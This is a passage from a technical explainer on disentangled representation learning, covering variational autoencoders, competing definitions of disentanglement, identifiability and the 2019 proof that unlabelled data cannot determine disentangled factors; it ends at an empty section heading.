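# Disentangled Representation Learning and the Limits of Learning It Without Supervision

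## Factors, representations and variational autoencoders

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to train models whose internal coordinates each track one underlying cause of variation in the data. In pictures of a single object, for instance, one coordinate would follow the object's horizontal position and another its size. Researchers call these causes factors of variation, and call the vector of numbers that a model computes from a picture the picture's representation, or code. Most of the work has tried to learn such codes from the pictures alone, without labels. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot determine a disentangled representation without further assumptions.

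This history matters to interpretability researchers because they face much the same problem. They look for directions in a neural network's activity that each stand for one thing, often using sparse autoencoders, which express that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. They have no list of true factors to check the result against. Disentanglement researchers have had longer to study when such a search has a single answer.

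### Two steps from factors to pictures

Nearly all of this work assumes that data are generated in two steps, as Locatello and colleagues describe. First, the values of a small number of factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), are drawn from a probability distribution p(z). Then the observation x, such as an image, is drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on those values. If the second step involves no chance, it is a function x = g(z), where g is called the mixing function. The learning algorithm receives many examples of x, but not z or g.

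The usual test case is a set of computer-generated images by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (Colour is nominally a sixth factor, but it is always white.)

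This design makes the problem about as clean as it can be. Every combination appears once, so the factors are exactly independent. Knowing that the shape is a heart, for example, gives no information about where it is. There is no noise, and Matthey and colleagues chose the steps so that all the images would differ. Each image therefore determines its factors, and g has an inverse. With photographs, neither independence nor an inverse is guaranteed. The data set's makers described it as a "unit test", the programmer's term for a small check that a component should pass before anyone relies on it.

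The 4,096 pixel values are themselves a representation, but an entangled one. Moving the heart one step to the right flips pixels along both of its sides, and enlarging it flips pixels all around the outline. A typical pixel responds to all five varying factors, and no single pixel is enough to determine any of them. The factors that matter most for a task also don't necessarily change the most pixels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of face photographs, where the person's identity may have the largest effect on the pixels even though a system for recognising expressions doesn't need it. An encoder that undid the mixing function would give each factor its own coordinate, so that changing one factor would change only that coordinate. This is the informal idea of disentanglement, but researchers have never agreed on a formal definition.

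### From factorial codes to disentanglement

The idea predates deep learning. In *Unsupervised Learning*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1989) argued that the redundancy of sensory messages, meaning the extent to which some parts of a signal predict others, supplies the knowledge in the brain's maps and models of the world. Barlow also held that a representation with independent elements lets an animal form associations with logical combinations of elements ("a heart, and on the left") as well as with single ones. Such a code is factorial, meaning that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. The five varying factors of dSprites are a factorial code for the data set, since each image has probability 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/40 × 1/32 × 1/32. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) judged that the original hypothesis had overemphasized compression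 and saving neurons.

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, introduced a procedure for training neural networks to produce codes whose units are independent of one another. Each code unit has a predictor, a network that learns to guess the unit's value from all the other units by minimising the squared error. The code units are trained to maximise the same error. If a unit takes only the values 0 and 1, and the other units don't help predict it, then it is independent of them. The predictors need to be nonlinear because a linear predictor would find no relationship if, for example, one unit were on exactly when one but not both of two others were on.

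Schmidhuber illustrated the benefit with retinal images in which several objects have independent positions. Pixels that belong to the same object are correlated, so a factorial code cannot give them separate symbols and has to use something like the object's position instead. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the experiments were toys and that he had no general proof of his conjecture that maximising the predictors' error would produce a factorial code wherever one existed. When training stuck at a poor solution, he suggested restarting from other random weights until a nearly factorial code turned up. This is a reasonable way to find independent symbols, because independence can be measured on the code itself, but it does not help anyone tell whether those symbols are the true factors.

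Independent component analysis (ICA) answered that question for one special case. It assumes that the observations are linear mixtures of independent sources, as when several microphones each pick up a different blend of the same voices. Locatello and colleagues recount that in 1994 Pierre Comon showed that the sources can be recovered, up to their order and scale, if the mixing is linear and the sources do not follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the sources cannot in general be recovered if the mixing is nonlinear. The linear method still had successes. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski applied a related algorithm to natural scenes and obtained edge detectors, much as Barlow had reasoned that a search for factorial codes would produce.

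But linear mixing describes most images poorly. Averaging a picture of a heart on the left with one of a heart on the right gives two faint hearts, whereas averaging their positions would give one heart in the middle. In *Representation Learning*, an influential review, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) doubted for similar reasons that a linear transformation could relate the independent factors of complex data to what a sensor records. They made disentangling a goal for deep networks and distinguished it from the older goal of invariance. An invariant feature ignores some kinds of variation, which is useful if they are known beforehand to be irrelevant. Often this isn't known, and a network may have to serve several tasks that need different factors, so Bengio and his colleagues recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

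Bengio and colleagues expected disentangled representations to be more robust to the structured variation in natural data, and to carry over from one task to another because tasks share factors. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), an essay by Bengio, likened disentangling to "pre-solving any possible task relevant to the observed data". A new task would depend on only a few coordinates, so a few labelled examples would be enough to learn it. Later writers added the hope of answering questions about interventions, such as what a scene would look like if only the lighting changed. All of these were conjectures. The 2012 review cites two transfer-learning contests from 2011 that representation-learning methods won, but the contests measured performance on new tasks and did not test whether disentangling contributed to it. The review also left open which training objective would produce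 disentangled codes, and whether fitting a good probabilistic model to the data would be enough.

### The variational autoencoder

Most later work adopted the variational autoencoder, or VAE, as its probabilistic model. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It builds on the ordinary autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an input into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the input from that code. An ordinary autoencoder is trained only to reduce reconstruction error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the codes can therefore gather in isolated clusters, and that decoding a point from the empty space between clusters gives meaningless output.

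A VAE models the data as generated in the same two steps. Here z denotes the model's own code, which need not match the true factors.

- The **prior**, p(z), is the distribution from which the model draws codes. The standard choice makes every coordinate an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The **decoder**, p(x|z), is a network that turns a code into a distribution over images. For dSprites it outputs 4,096 numbers, each the probability that one pixel is white.
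- The **posterior**, p(z|x), says which codes could have produced a given image, and how probable each is. By Bayes' rule it equals p(x|z)p(z)/p(x). Computing p(x) means integrating over every possible code, which is infeasible when the decoder is a neural network.
- The **encoder**, q(z|x), is a second network that approximates the posterior. For each image it outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every coordinate j of the code, which together define a Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates.

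After training, researchers usually take the vector of means as the representation.

Training needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the VAE uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, use it to derive the training objective in a few lines. For any code z, p(x) equals p(x, z)/p(z|x). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and averaging over codes from the encoder gives

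log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where E stands for that average. The KL divergence on the right is the encoder's error in approximating the posterior. It cannot be negative, so the average in front of it is never larger than log p(x), and for this reason it has the name evidence lower bound. Raising the bound makes the data more probable under the model, or makes the encoder more accurate, or both. Since p(x, z) = p(x|z)p(z), the same bound also has a more familiar form:

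E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Training maximises the average of this VAE objective over images. The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder gives high probability to the encoder's input image. The KL term penalises codes that depart from the prior. When the distributions are Gaussian, it is exactly ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²), with one term per coordinate.

A small calculation shows how the terms trade off. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image incurs no penalty and carries no information. If a coordinate instead records the heart's horizontal position fairly precisely, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for some image, the formula gives a penalty of about 2.3. A pixel that the decoder leaves at even odds contributes a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, to the reconstruction term, so recording the position is worthwhile if it determines the values of at least four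 such pixels. Coordinates that reduce the reconstruction loss by less than their penalty drift back towards the prior. In their first experiments, Kingma and Welling found that surplus coordinates did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to this regularising effect. The effect is convenient for disentanglement research, where a code commonly has ten coordinates and dSprites has five varying factors.

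The code is a random draw, and gradient-based training cannot pass derivatives through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick solves this by drawing noise ε from a standard Gaussian and setting z = μ + σε, which makes the code a differentiable function of the encoder's outputs. The noise also regularises the model. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that shrinking the noise to zero and dropping the KL term turns the VAE back into an ordinary autoencoder.

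The VAE objective favors good reconstructions and codes that stay near the prior, but it has no term for the true factors. Later methods adjust the balance between these two goals in the hope that the coordinates will correspond to the factors. The first of these methods, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a constant.

### Identifiability and inductive bias

Whether a learned code's coordinates must match the underlying factors is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, up to a stated set of harmless changes. If a scale only ever shows the combined weight of the same two parcels, repeated weighing can't determine what each parcel weighs, so the separate weights are not identifiable. For disentangled codes, the harmless changes include reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. For example, it makes no difference whether a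 coordinate for horizontal position increases to the left or to the right.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. A model is statistically identifiable if any two optimal training runs give encoders f and f′ with f = h∘f′ for some harmless change h. For example, two runs on dSprites that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, might both devote a coordinate to size, the third in one run and the seventh in the other. Structural identifiability requires that every optimal run recover the true factors u, so that h∘f = u. In the example, the size coordinate would have to follow the size that Matthey and colleagues set. Both definitions also have a version that allows an error of up to ε.

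Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but the converse is false. If every run on dSprites learned one coordinate for the sum of the horizontal and vertical positions and another for their difference, the runs would agree perfectly, but none would have recovered the two positions as separate coordinates. This matters in practice because researchers can test agreement by retraining the model, but they need the true factors to test correctness, and real data seldom provide them.

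Which changes count as harmless matters just as much. In theory, GPT-type language models trained perfectly on infinite data would all learn the same representation in the next-to-last layer, up to an invertible linear map. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average error was 0.219 of the width of the representation space when they matched coordinates one to one, and 0.131 when they used the best linear map. But a linear map can mix all the coordinates, so this kind of agreement does not show that any individual coordinate is meaningful.

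An inductive bias is any assumption in a model, training method or data set that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, and so favours solutions that treat a heart on the left like a heart on the right. Many of the general-purpose priors that Bengio and colleagues list are also inductive biases, such as the assumptions that only a few factors matter for any one observation and that important factors change slowly over time. A bias can make training runs agree without making them correct. For example, a preference for slowly changing coordinates will steer every run on a video towards whatever changes slowly in it, which in footage from a fixed camera may be the daylight rather than the people walking past.

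## Deciding what counts as disentangled

Informally, a code is disentangled if changing one factor changes one coordinate. This definition leaves open whether a factor may occupy two coordinates, what to do when two factors tend to occur together, and where the list of factors comes from. Researchers have answered these questions differently, so a code that satisfies one definition can fail another.

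### One factor, one coordinate

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, split disentanglement into three properties. A code is modular if each coordinate carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor occupies one coordinate, or at most a few. It is explicit if a simple function of the code, such as a linear one, gives each factor's value. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently proposed nearly the same three properties but called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. In scores based on their framework, "disentanglement" therefore means modularity alone.

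A code can easily have one of these properties without the others. On dSprites, a code that stores the size twice is modular but not compact. A single coordinate that held the horizontal position in its whole-number part and the vertical position in its decimals would be compact but not modular. A code that stores the sum and difference of the two positions is neither modular nor compact, but it is explicit, because a linear function recovers the positions. A code that leaves out orientation can still be perfectly modular, so modularity alone can't define disentanglement.

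For Eastwood and Williams, the ideal code with as many coordinates as factors is the list of factors itself, possibly reordered and rescaled. Any extra coordinates should carry no information about the factors.

Compactness is the most disputed of the three. Orientations of 359° and 1° look almost the same, but as single numbers they are far apart. Coding the angle θ as the pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close but requires a second coordinate. Ridgeway and Mozer dropped compactness from their definition partly for this reason, and partly because they expected a network forced to find a minimal code to get stuck more often in training. Eastwood and Williams kept it, though they conceded that a model with a standard Gaussian prior cannot accurately capture a circular factor in one coordinate.

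Explicitness depends on what counts as a "simple" function for reading the code. A large enough network can compute the heart's position from the pixels, so if any function were allowed, raw pixels would count as fully informative. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of the Eastwood and Williams framework, therefore treats explicitness separately from the amount of information in the code.

### Symmetries of the world

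Defining any of these properties requires a list of true factors. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) tried to replace the list with something more basic, the transformations that change some aspects of the world and leave others unchanged. They called these transformations symmetries, as physicists do.

Their example is a grid world with a single object, which can move up, down, left or right and step through a ring of colours. The grid wraps around, so an object that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The transformations form a group, so any two in succession make another, and each can be undone by another. This group is a direct product of three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Every transformation combines one member of each subgroup, applied in any order.

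Let f be the map from states of the world to codes. A representation is disentangled with respect to these subgroups if it meets three conditions:

1. Each transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state w.
3. The code splits into separate parts, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

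Suppose the grid has four columns, numbered 0 to 3. The code (x, y, c), which lists column, row and colour, meets the conditions. Moving right adds one to x, or returns it from 3 to 0, and leaves y and c alone. Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which every counterpart must be multiplication by a matrix. The code (x, y, c) fails this version because no multiplication turns column 0 into column 1. Placing the columns around a circle and coding each as (cos 90°x, sin 90°x) solves this. Column 3 becomes (0, −1), and a quarter-turn takes it to (1, 0), which is column 0. Each factor now needs two numbers. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that in such a world no linear code for position can use fewer than four numbers. The linear version therefore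 rules out strict compactness, the property that Ridgeway and Mozer had thought dispensable.

Under this definition, rotations in three dimensions can't be split into a separate part of the code for each axis, because the order of the rotations matters. If an arrow pointing straight up along the z axis is turned by 90° about the x axis and then by 90° about the y axis, it ends up lying along the y axis. In the opposite order, it ends up along the x axis. The rotations are therefore not a direct product of the three subgroups, and orientation has to be a single part of the code, although it can still be separate from colour. Higgins and colleagues reasonably present this as an explanation of why attempts to separate the three rotations fail, but anyone who needs the three angles separately must use another definition.

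The definition also leaves open which subgroups to use, and choosing them amounts to choosing the list of factors. In the grid world, one subgroup could move the object right and advance its colour at the same time, while another advanced the colour alone. Applied in any order, the two together produce every combination of horizontal moves and colour changes. The code (x, c − x) is disentangled with respect to this pair, although its second coordinate mixes colour with position. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed decompositions exist. They assume that the world has a "natural" one and leave finding it to future work, suggesting that an agent could do so by acting.

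Caselles-Dupré and colleagues went further and argued that learning a representation of this kind requires interaction. Suppose an agent can be red, green or blue, and the action "next colour" steps through the colours in that order in one world but goes from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds can produce the same still images, so an agent can't learn from stills alone what the action does. It needs transitions, each made up of an image, an action and the image that follows. The proof is sound, but it concerns the effects of transformations, which the symmetry definition includes in the representation. In their experiment, a VAE trained on still images recovered the object's two position coordinates, up to scale. Transitions were needed only to learn the effect of each move, including the wrap-around. The theorem therefore leaves open whether still images are enough to separate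 the factors.

### Interventions and resampling

A causal definition also appeals to change but doesn't need a group. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, require that factors do not cause one another, but allow them to share a common cause. In their example, 3D printers can make certain shapes only in some colours, so seeing an object's colour gives information about its shape, but repainting the object does not alter its shape. In symbols, p(shape | do(colour)) = p(shape), where "do" means that someone sets the colour from outside, even though p(shape | colour) may differ from p(shape). In a good code, the coordinates for shape, of which there may be several, should stay the same when someone changes only the colour.

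This suits a robot that must grasp objects of any colour, but it excludes factors that affect one another. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows such factors and treats parts of the code as measurements of them. A part measures a factor exclusively if that factor is its only causal parent. The paper argues that exclusive measurement isn't always necessary. A researcher who only wants to adjust for several confounding variables can use a part that mixes them, provided the mixing is invertible. Estimating an average treatment effect is more demanding, because an unknown nonlinear distortion of the treatment or the outcome would spoil the estimate.

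Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, replace interventions with resampling. Suppose a model generates pictures from three coordinates, and the first is supposed to control size. The first coordinate is consistent if fixing it and redrawing the other two never changes the size. It is restricted if redrawing it while the other two stay fixed changes nothing but the size. If it sets both size and colour, it can be consistent without being restricted. If it changes only size but another coordinate changes size too, it is restricted without being consistent. Shu and colleagues found examples of both failures, for object colour, among existing trained models.

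A coordinate disentangles a factor if it is both consistent and restricted. A whole code is disentangled if every coordinate is consistent or if every coordinate is restricted. For example, if size depends only on the first coordinate, shape only on the second and colour only on the third, then changing the first cannot affect shape or colour. Pairs of images that share a factor are enough to check an encoder against these definitions, even if the factors' values are unknown.

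Under mild assumptions, this kind of disentanglement means that each factor is an invertible function of its own coordinate. Researchers studying identifiability usually start from that condition and aim to recover the factors up to permutation and coordinate-wise change. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, distinguish three standard levels. The strictest allows only reordering and rescaling, which is the ideal of Eastwood and Williams. The next allows any smooth invertible change to each coordinate separately, such as replacing size with its cube. The third allows any invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift), so it would accept the sum and difference of two positions in place of the positions themselves.

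### When factors are correlated

The choice of definition matters when factors are correlated. In a dataset with equal numbers of red and blue objects, each round or square, 80 per cent of the red ones might be round and 80 per cent of the blue ones square. An object's colour then carries about 0.28 bits of information about its shape, out of a possible 1 bit. Ridgeway and Mozer define an ideally modular coordinate as one that has no mutual information with any factor but its own. Shu and colleagues point out that even a perfect copy of the colour fails this standard.

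Another code could record the colour and whether the shape is the usual one for that colour. These two coordinates are exactly independent, because the shape is the usual one 80 per cent of the time for either colour. A definition based on independence would therefore rank this code above the plain list of colour and shape. But repainting an object changes both coordinates, so the code fails the causal test.

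The same conflict appears in trained models. Across 4,260 models, *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) finds that methods which favour independent coordinates fail to separate correlated factors. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that independent parts of a code cannot represent correlated factors even with full supervision, and proposes making the parts independent only after conditioning on the correlated attributes. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, instead require variables that are minimal and sufficient, which roughly means that a coordinate should keep all the information the data contain about its factor and nothing more. A coordinate that copies the colour meets this requirement even when colour and shape are correlated, because it carries no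 information about shape beyond what the colour itself provides.

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, still defines disentanglement in terms of independence. For smooth generators, it is a factorisation of the data's probability density into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one coordinate. This definition needs no externally supplied list of factors, but correlated quantities, such as colour and shape above, cannot be factors under it.

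### A ball on a field

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also want a definition that determines what the factors are, but without relying on independence. They illustrate the problem with a ball on a field. Its position can be described by (x, y), the distances along two sides, or by (r, θ), the distance and direction from a central point. Each pair is an invertible function of the other, and each coordinate in one pair depends on both coordinates in the other.

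Their first condition is that small changes in different factors should move the observation in perpendicular directions. Both (x, y) and polar coordinates meet this condition for the ball's position, since moving along one side of the field is perpendicular to moving along the other, and moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the centre. Their second condition is that every combination of factor values should be possible. On a rectangular field this favours (x, y), because the greatest possible r depends on the direction. Factors can be correlated and still meet this condition. Temperature falls with altitude, for example, but a mountain hut can have a heated room. Under some technical assumptions, Simon and colleagues prove that the two conditions determine the factors up to permutation and coordinate-wise change.

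On a circular field, however, the second condition favours (r, θ), because every distance up to the edge is possible in every direction, whereas a ball at the far left cannot also be at the far top. If all positions are equally likely, independence favours the same coordinates as the second condition on each field. The preferred coordinates thus depend on the shape of the region that the data cover. That is sensible if they are to serve as freely adjustable "sliders", but they may not be the coordinates a person had in mind. The symmetry definition can avoid the choice by treating position as a single two-dimensional part of the code.

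### A circuit with redundant factors

The number of factors is clear for the ball, but in a resistor circuit that Joshi and colleagues describe, it depends on the level of description. The circuit's four factors are ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. An experimenter can measure all four but can vary only two independently, because R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR. For example, if the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 °C and rises by 0.4 ohms per degree, it must be 110 ohms at 45 °C, and a current of 0.1 amperes then requires 11 volts.

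Here nobody can change the voltage while holding the other three constant. This is different from correlation. A thermostat might make temperature and current correlated, but each could still vary while the other stayed fixed. A code with only T and I omits half of the list but loses no information, and including a coordinate for V is not wrong either. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

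The stricter definitions reject the list of four for different reasons. Temperature affects resistance, which breaks the causal requirement of Suter and colleagues, and most combinations of the four values are impossible. But the replacement favoured by the second condition of Simon and colleagues depends on what the experimenter controls. The condition favours temperature and current if the experimenter sets those two freely, and temperature and voltage if the experimenter sets the voltage instead of the current.

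The definitions therefore suit different purposes:

| Definition | What it permits | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity and explicitness, with or without compactness | Several coordinates per factor, unless compactness is required | The factors are known and independent, and people will read the coordinates |
| Symmetry subgroups, as in Higgins and colleagues | Parts of any dimension, with any axes inside each part | An agent can act, and the transformations are reversible and known |
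| Robustness to interventions, as in Suter and colleagues | Factors with a common cause, and groups of coordinates | A task must ignore changes in certain factors, and the factors do not cause one another |
| Consistency and restrictiveness, as in Shu and colleagues | Correlated factors, and invertible changes to each factor's part | Pairs of observations are available, or only some factors matter |
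| Recovery up to permutation and coordinate-wise change | Reordering, and stretching or bending of single coordinates | The aim is to prove that a method finds the true factors |
| Minimal and sufficient variables, as in Almudévar and Ortega | Correlated factors | The factors are known but correlated |
| Independent parts of the data density, as in Allen | Reordering and sign changes, but no correlation | There is no list of factors, and independence is plausible |
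| Perpendicular effects with all combinations possible, as in Simon and colleagues | Correlated factors, and coordinate-wise changes | There is no list of factors, and the coordinates should be free controls |

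## Checking whether unlabelled data can settle the answer: the 2019 impossibility theorem

Suppose a disentangled code must have one coordinate for each true factor. Training on unlabelled data cannot, in general, find such a code, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from an entangled one. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any model with two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many other models produce exactly the same data from thoroughly mixed versions of those factors.

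### The statement

Let the number of factors d be at least two, and let z = (z₁, …, z_d) follow any distribution P whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that map the support of z (the set of values it can take) onto itself and have these two properties:

1. ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u.
2. P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in the support.

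The first property means that every new coordinate responds to every old factor, except perhaps at a set of points with probability zero. Locatello and colleagues then call z and f(z) "completely entangled". The second property means that f(z) has the same distribution as z, so the new coordinates are also independent.

For example, suppose the factors are an object's horizontal position and its size, which are independent and evenly spread over their ranges. The theorem shows that there are two other quantities, each depending on both position and size, that are also independent and evenly spread. No test of independence can therefore tell the two pairs apart.

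### The proof

The proof relies on a symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. The density of several independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Most distributions lack this symmetry. Points spread evenly over a square, for instance, form a diamond after a turn of 45 degrees. Locatello and colleagues therefore convert the factors to Gaussians, rotate those, and convert back:

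1. Replace each factor by its rank, meaning the probability that the factor is no larger than its present value. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to a Gaussian value with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. A rank of 0.9 becomes 1.28, because 90 per cent of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The covariance matrix of the result is AAᵀ, which is the identity, so the coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians. But each is now a blend of all the old ones.
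4. Apply Φ to turn the new values into ranks, and then turn each rank back into a value on the scale of the original factor.

If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, they are already ranks, and the first step changes nothing. A rotation by 45 degrees takes (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Three starting points then work out as follows:

| Stage | Starting point | Only the first factor changed | Only the second factor changed |
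|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Gaussian values | (1.28, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.28, 1.28) |
| After rotation | (0.91, 0.91) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.81) |
| New coordinates | (0.82, 0.82) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.97) |

Lowering the first factor from 0.9 to 0.5 moves both new coordinates from 0.82 to 0.5. Raising the second factor from 0.5 to 0.9 also moves both, but in opposite directions.

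This happens almost everywhere because, by the chain rule, the derivative ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by the slopes of the one-dimensional conversions, and those slopes are almost never zero. At the starting point in the table, the Jacobian of f has rows of about (1.07, −0.47) and (1.07, 0.47). Its determinant is 1, as it must be for f to keep evenly spread points evenly spread. The map stretches the square in some directions and squeezes it in others, but preserves area.

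Any orthogonal matrix with no zero entries works, and Locatello and colleagues show how to construct infinitely many. For any α between 0 and 0.5, let v be the vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), and let A = I − 2vvᵀ. The diagonal entries of A are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ, and none of them is zero. Each α gives a different f. With α = 0.25, for example, f maps the point (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.74, 0.13) instead of (0.82, 0.82).

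### Two programs that make the same images

One program could draw a position and a size, z, and render the image g(z). A second could draw ẑ from the same distribution but render g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). When the second program draws (0.82, 0.82), it computes (0.9, 0.5) and renders the image that the first program makes from (0.9, 0.5). Since f preserves the distribution, f⁻¹(ẑ) has the same distribution as z, so every image is equally probable under both programs. This also holds if rendering involves chance, because the second program then draws its image from p(x|z) with z = f⁻¹(ẑ), and averaging over all codes gives the same p(x).

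Suppose a training method produces an encoder that recovers z perfectly. The encoder is disentangled if the first program made the images and completely entangled if the second one did. The method receives only images, so it cannot adapt the encoder to the program that made them, and it must fail for at least one of the two programs.

More unlabelled data would not help, because even unlimited images would only reveal p(x) exactly, and p(x) is the same for both programs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the most similar examples becomes reliable as the data grow without limit. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem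 and Monti, 2023) points out, identifiability is a property of the statistical model, not of the method used to fit it.

### Why linear mixing is different

Statisticians met the rotation problem long before deep learning, in factor analysis, which models observed variables as linear mixtures of uncorrelated Gaussian factors. Rotating the factors and rotating the mixing matrix the other way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti also explain the problem by counting. Apart from its mean, a Gaussian distribution is determined by its covariances, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of a square mixing matrix.

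Linear ICA avoids the problem because, as Comon showed, independent sources s can be recovered from linear mixtures x = As if the matrix A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate this with two uniform sources. Their values fill a square, and linear mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of A, so in principle one could find A from the edges. Transforming the mixtures so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance turns the parallelogram into a tilted square, leaving only the angle of tilt to be found. Two Gaussian sources would give a round cloud at this stage, with no tilt to measure.

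The linear result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of the 1950s, according to *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021). Two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Any linear unmixing that still blends two non-Gaussian sources therefore leaves its outputs dependent, which a good enough test can detect. If several sources are Gaussian, the others can still be recovered, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other.

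In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) stresses that this exception is not an artefact of the proofs. Forré also proves that the linear result can still hold when the measurements contain Gaussian noise. The main requirement is that no source can be split into an independent Gaussian part and a remainder.

### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

If the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). Their method, now usually called the Darmois construction after the mathematician Georges Darmois, builds independent components one at a time. The first component is the rank of the first observed variable. The second is the rank of the second variable among cases with the same value of the first, and so on:

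yᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Each component is uniform whatever the values of the earlier ones, so all of them are independent.

People's heights and weights are correlated, but they can be converted into two independent components, such as a person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair that is also independent, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair. Any observed variable can be turned into an independent component in this way, by starting with that variable.

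The construction can fail to recover the sources even when linear ICA would succeed. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observed variables be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Linear ICA can recover both sources, since neither is Gaussian. When s₁ + s₂ is at most 1, the Darmois construction gives y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂). Sources of 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, become 0.08 and 0.25. Both components depend on both sources, yet they are independent of each other, just as the sources were.

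The 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues gives a counting argument that helps explain the difference. Near any point, a smooth nonlinear mixing function is nearly linear, and its Jacobian plays the role of A. For n sources, this matrix has n(n − 1) unknowns once the scales are fixed, and independence gives n(n − 1)/2 equations at each point. With linear mixing, the matrix is the same everywhere, so a second point provides the missing equations. With nonlinear mixing, the matrix changes from point to point, so half of the unknowns remain undetermined.

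### What the 2019 theorem added

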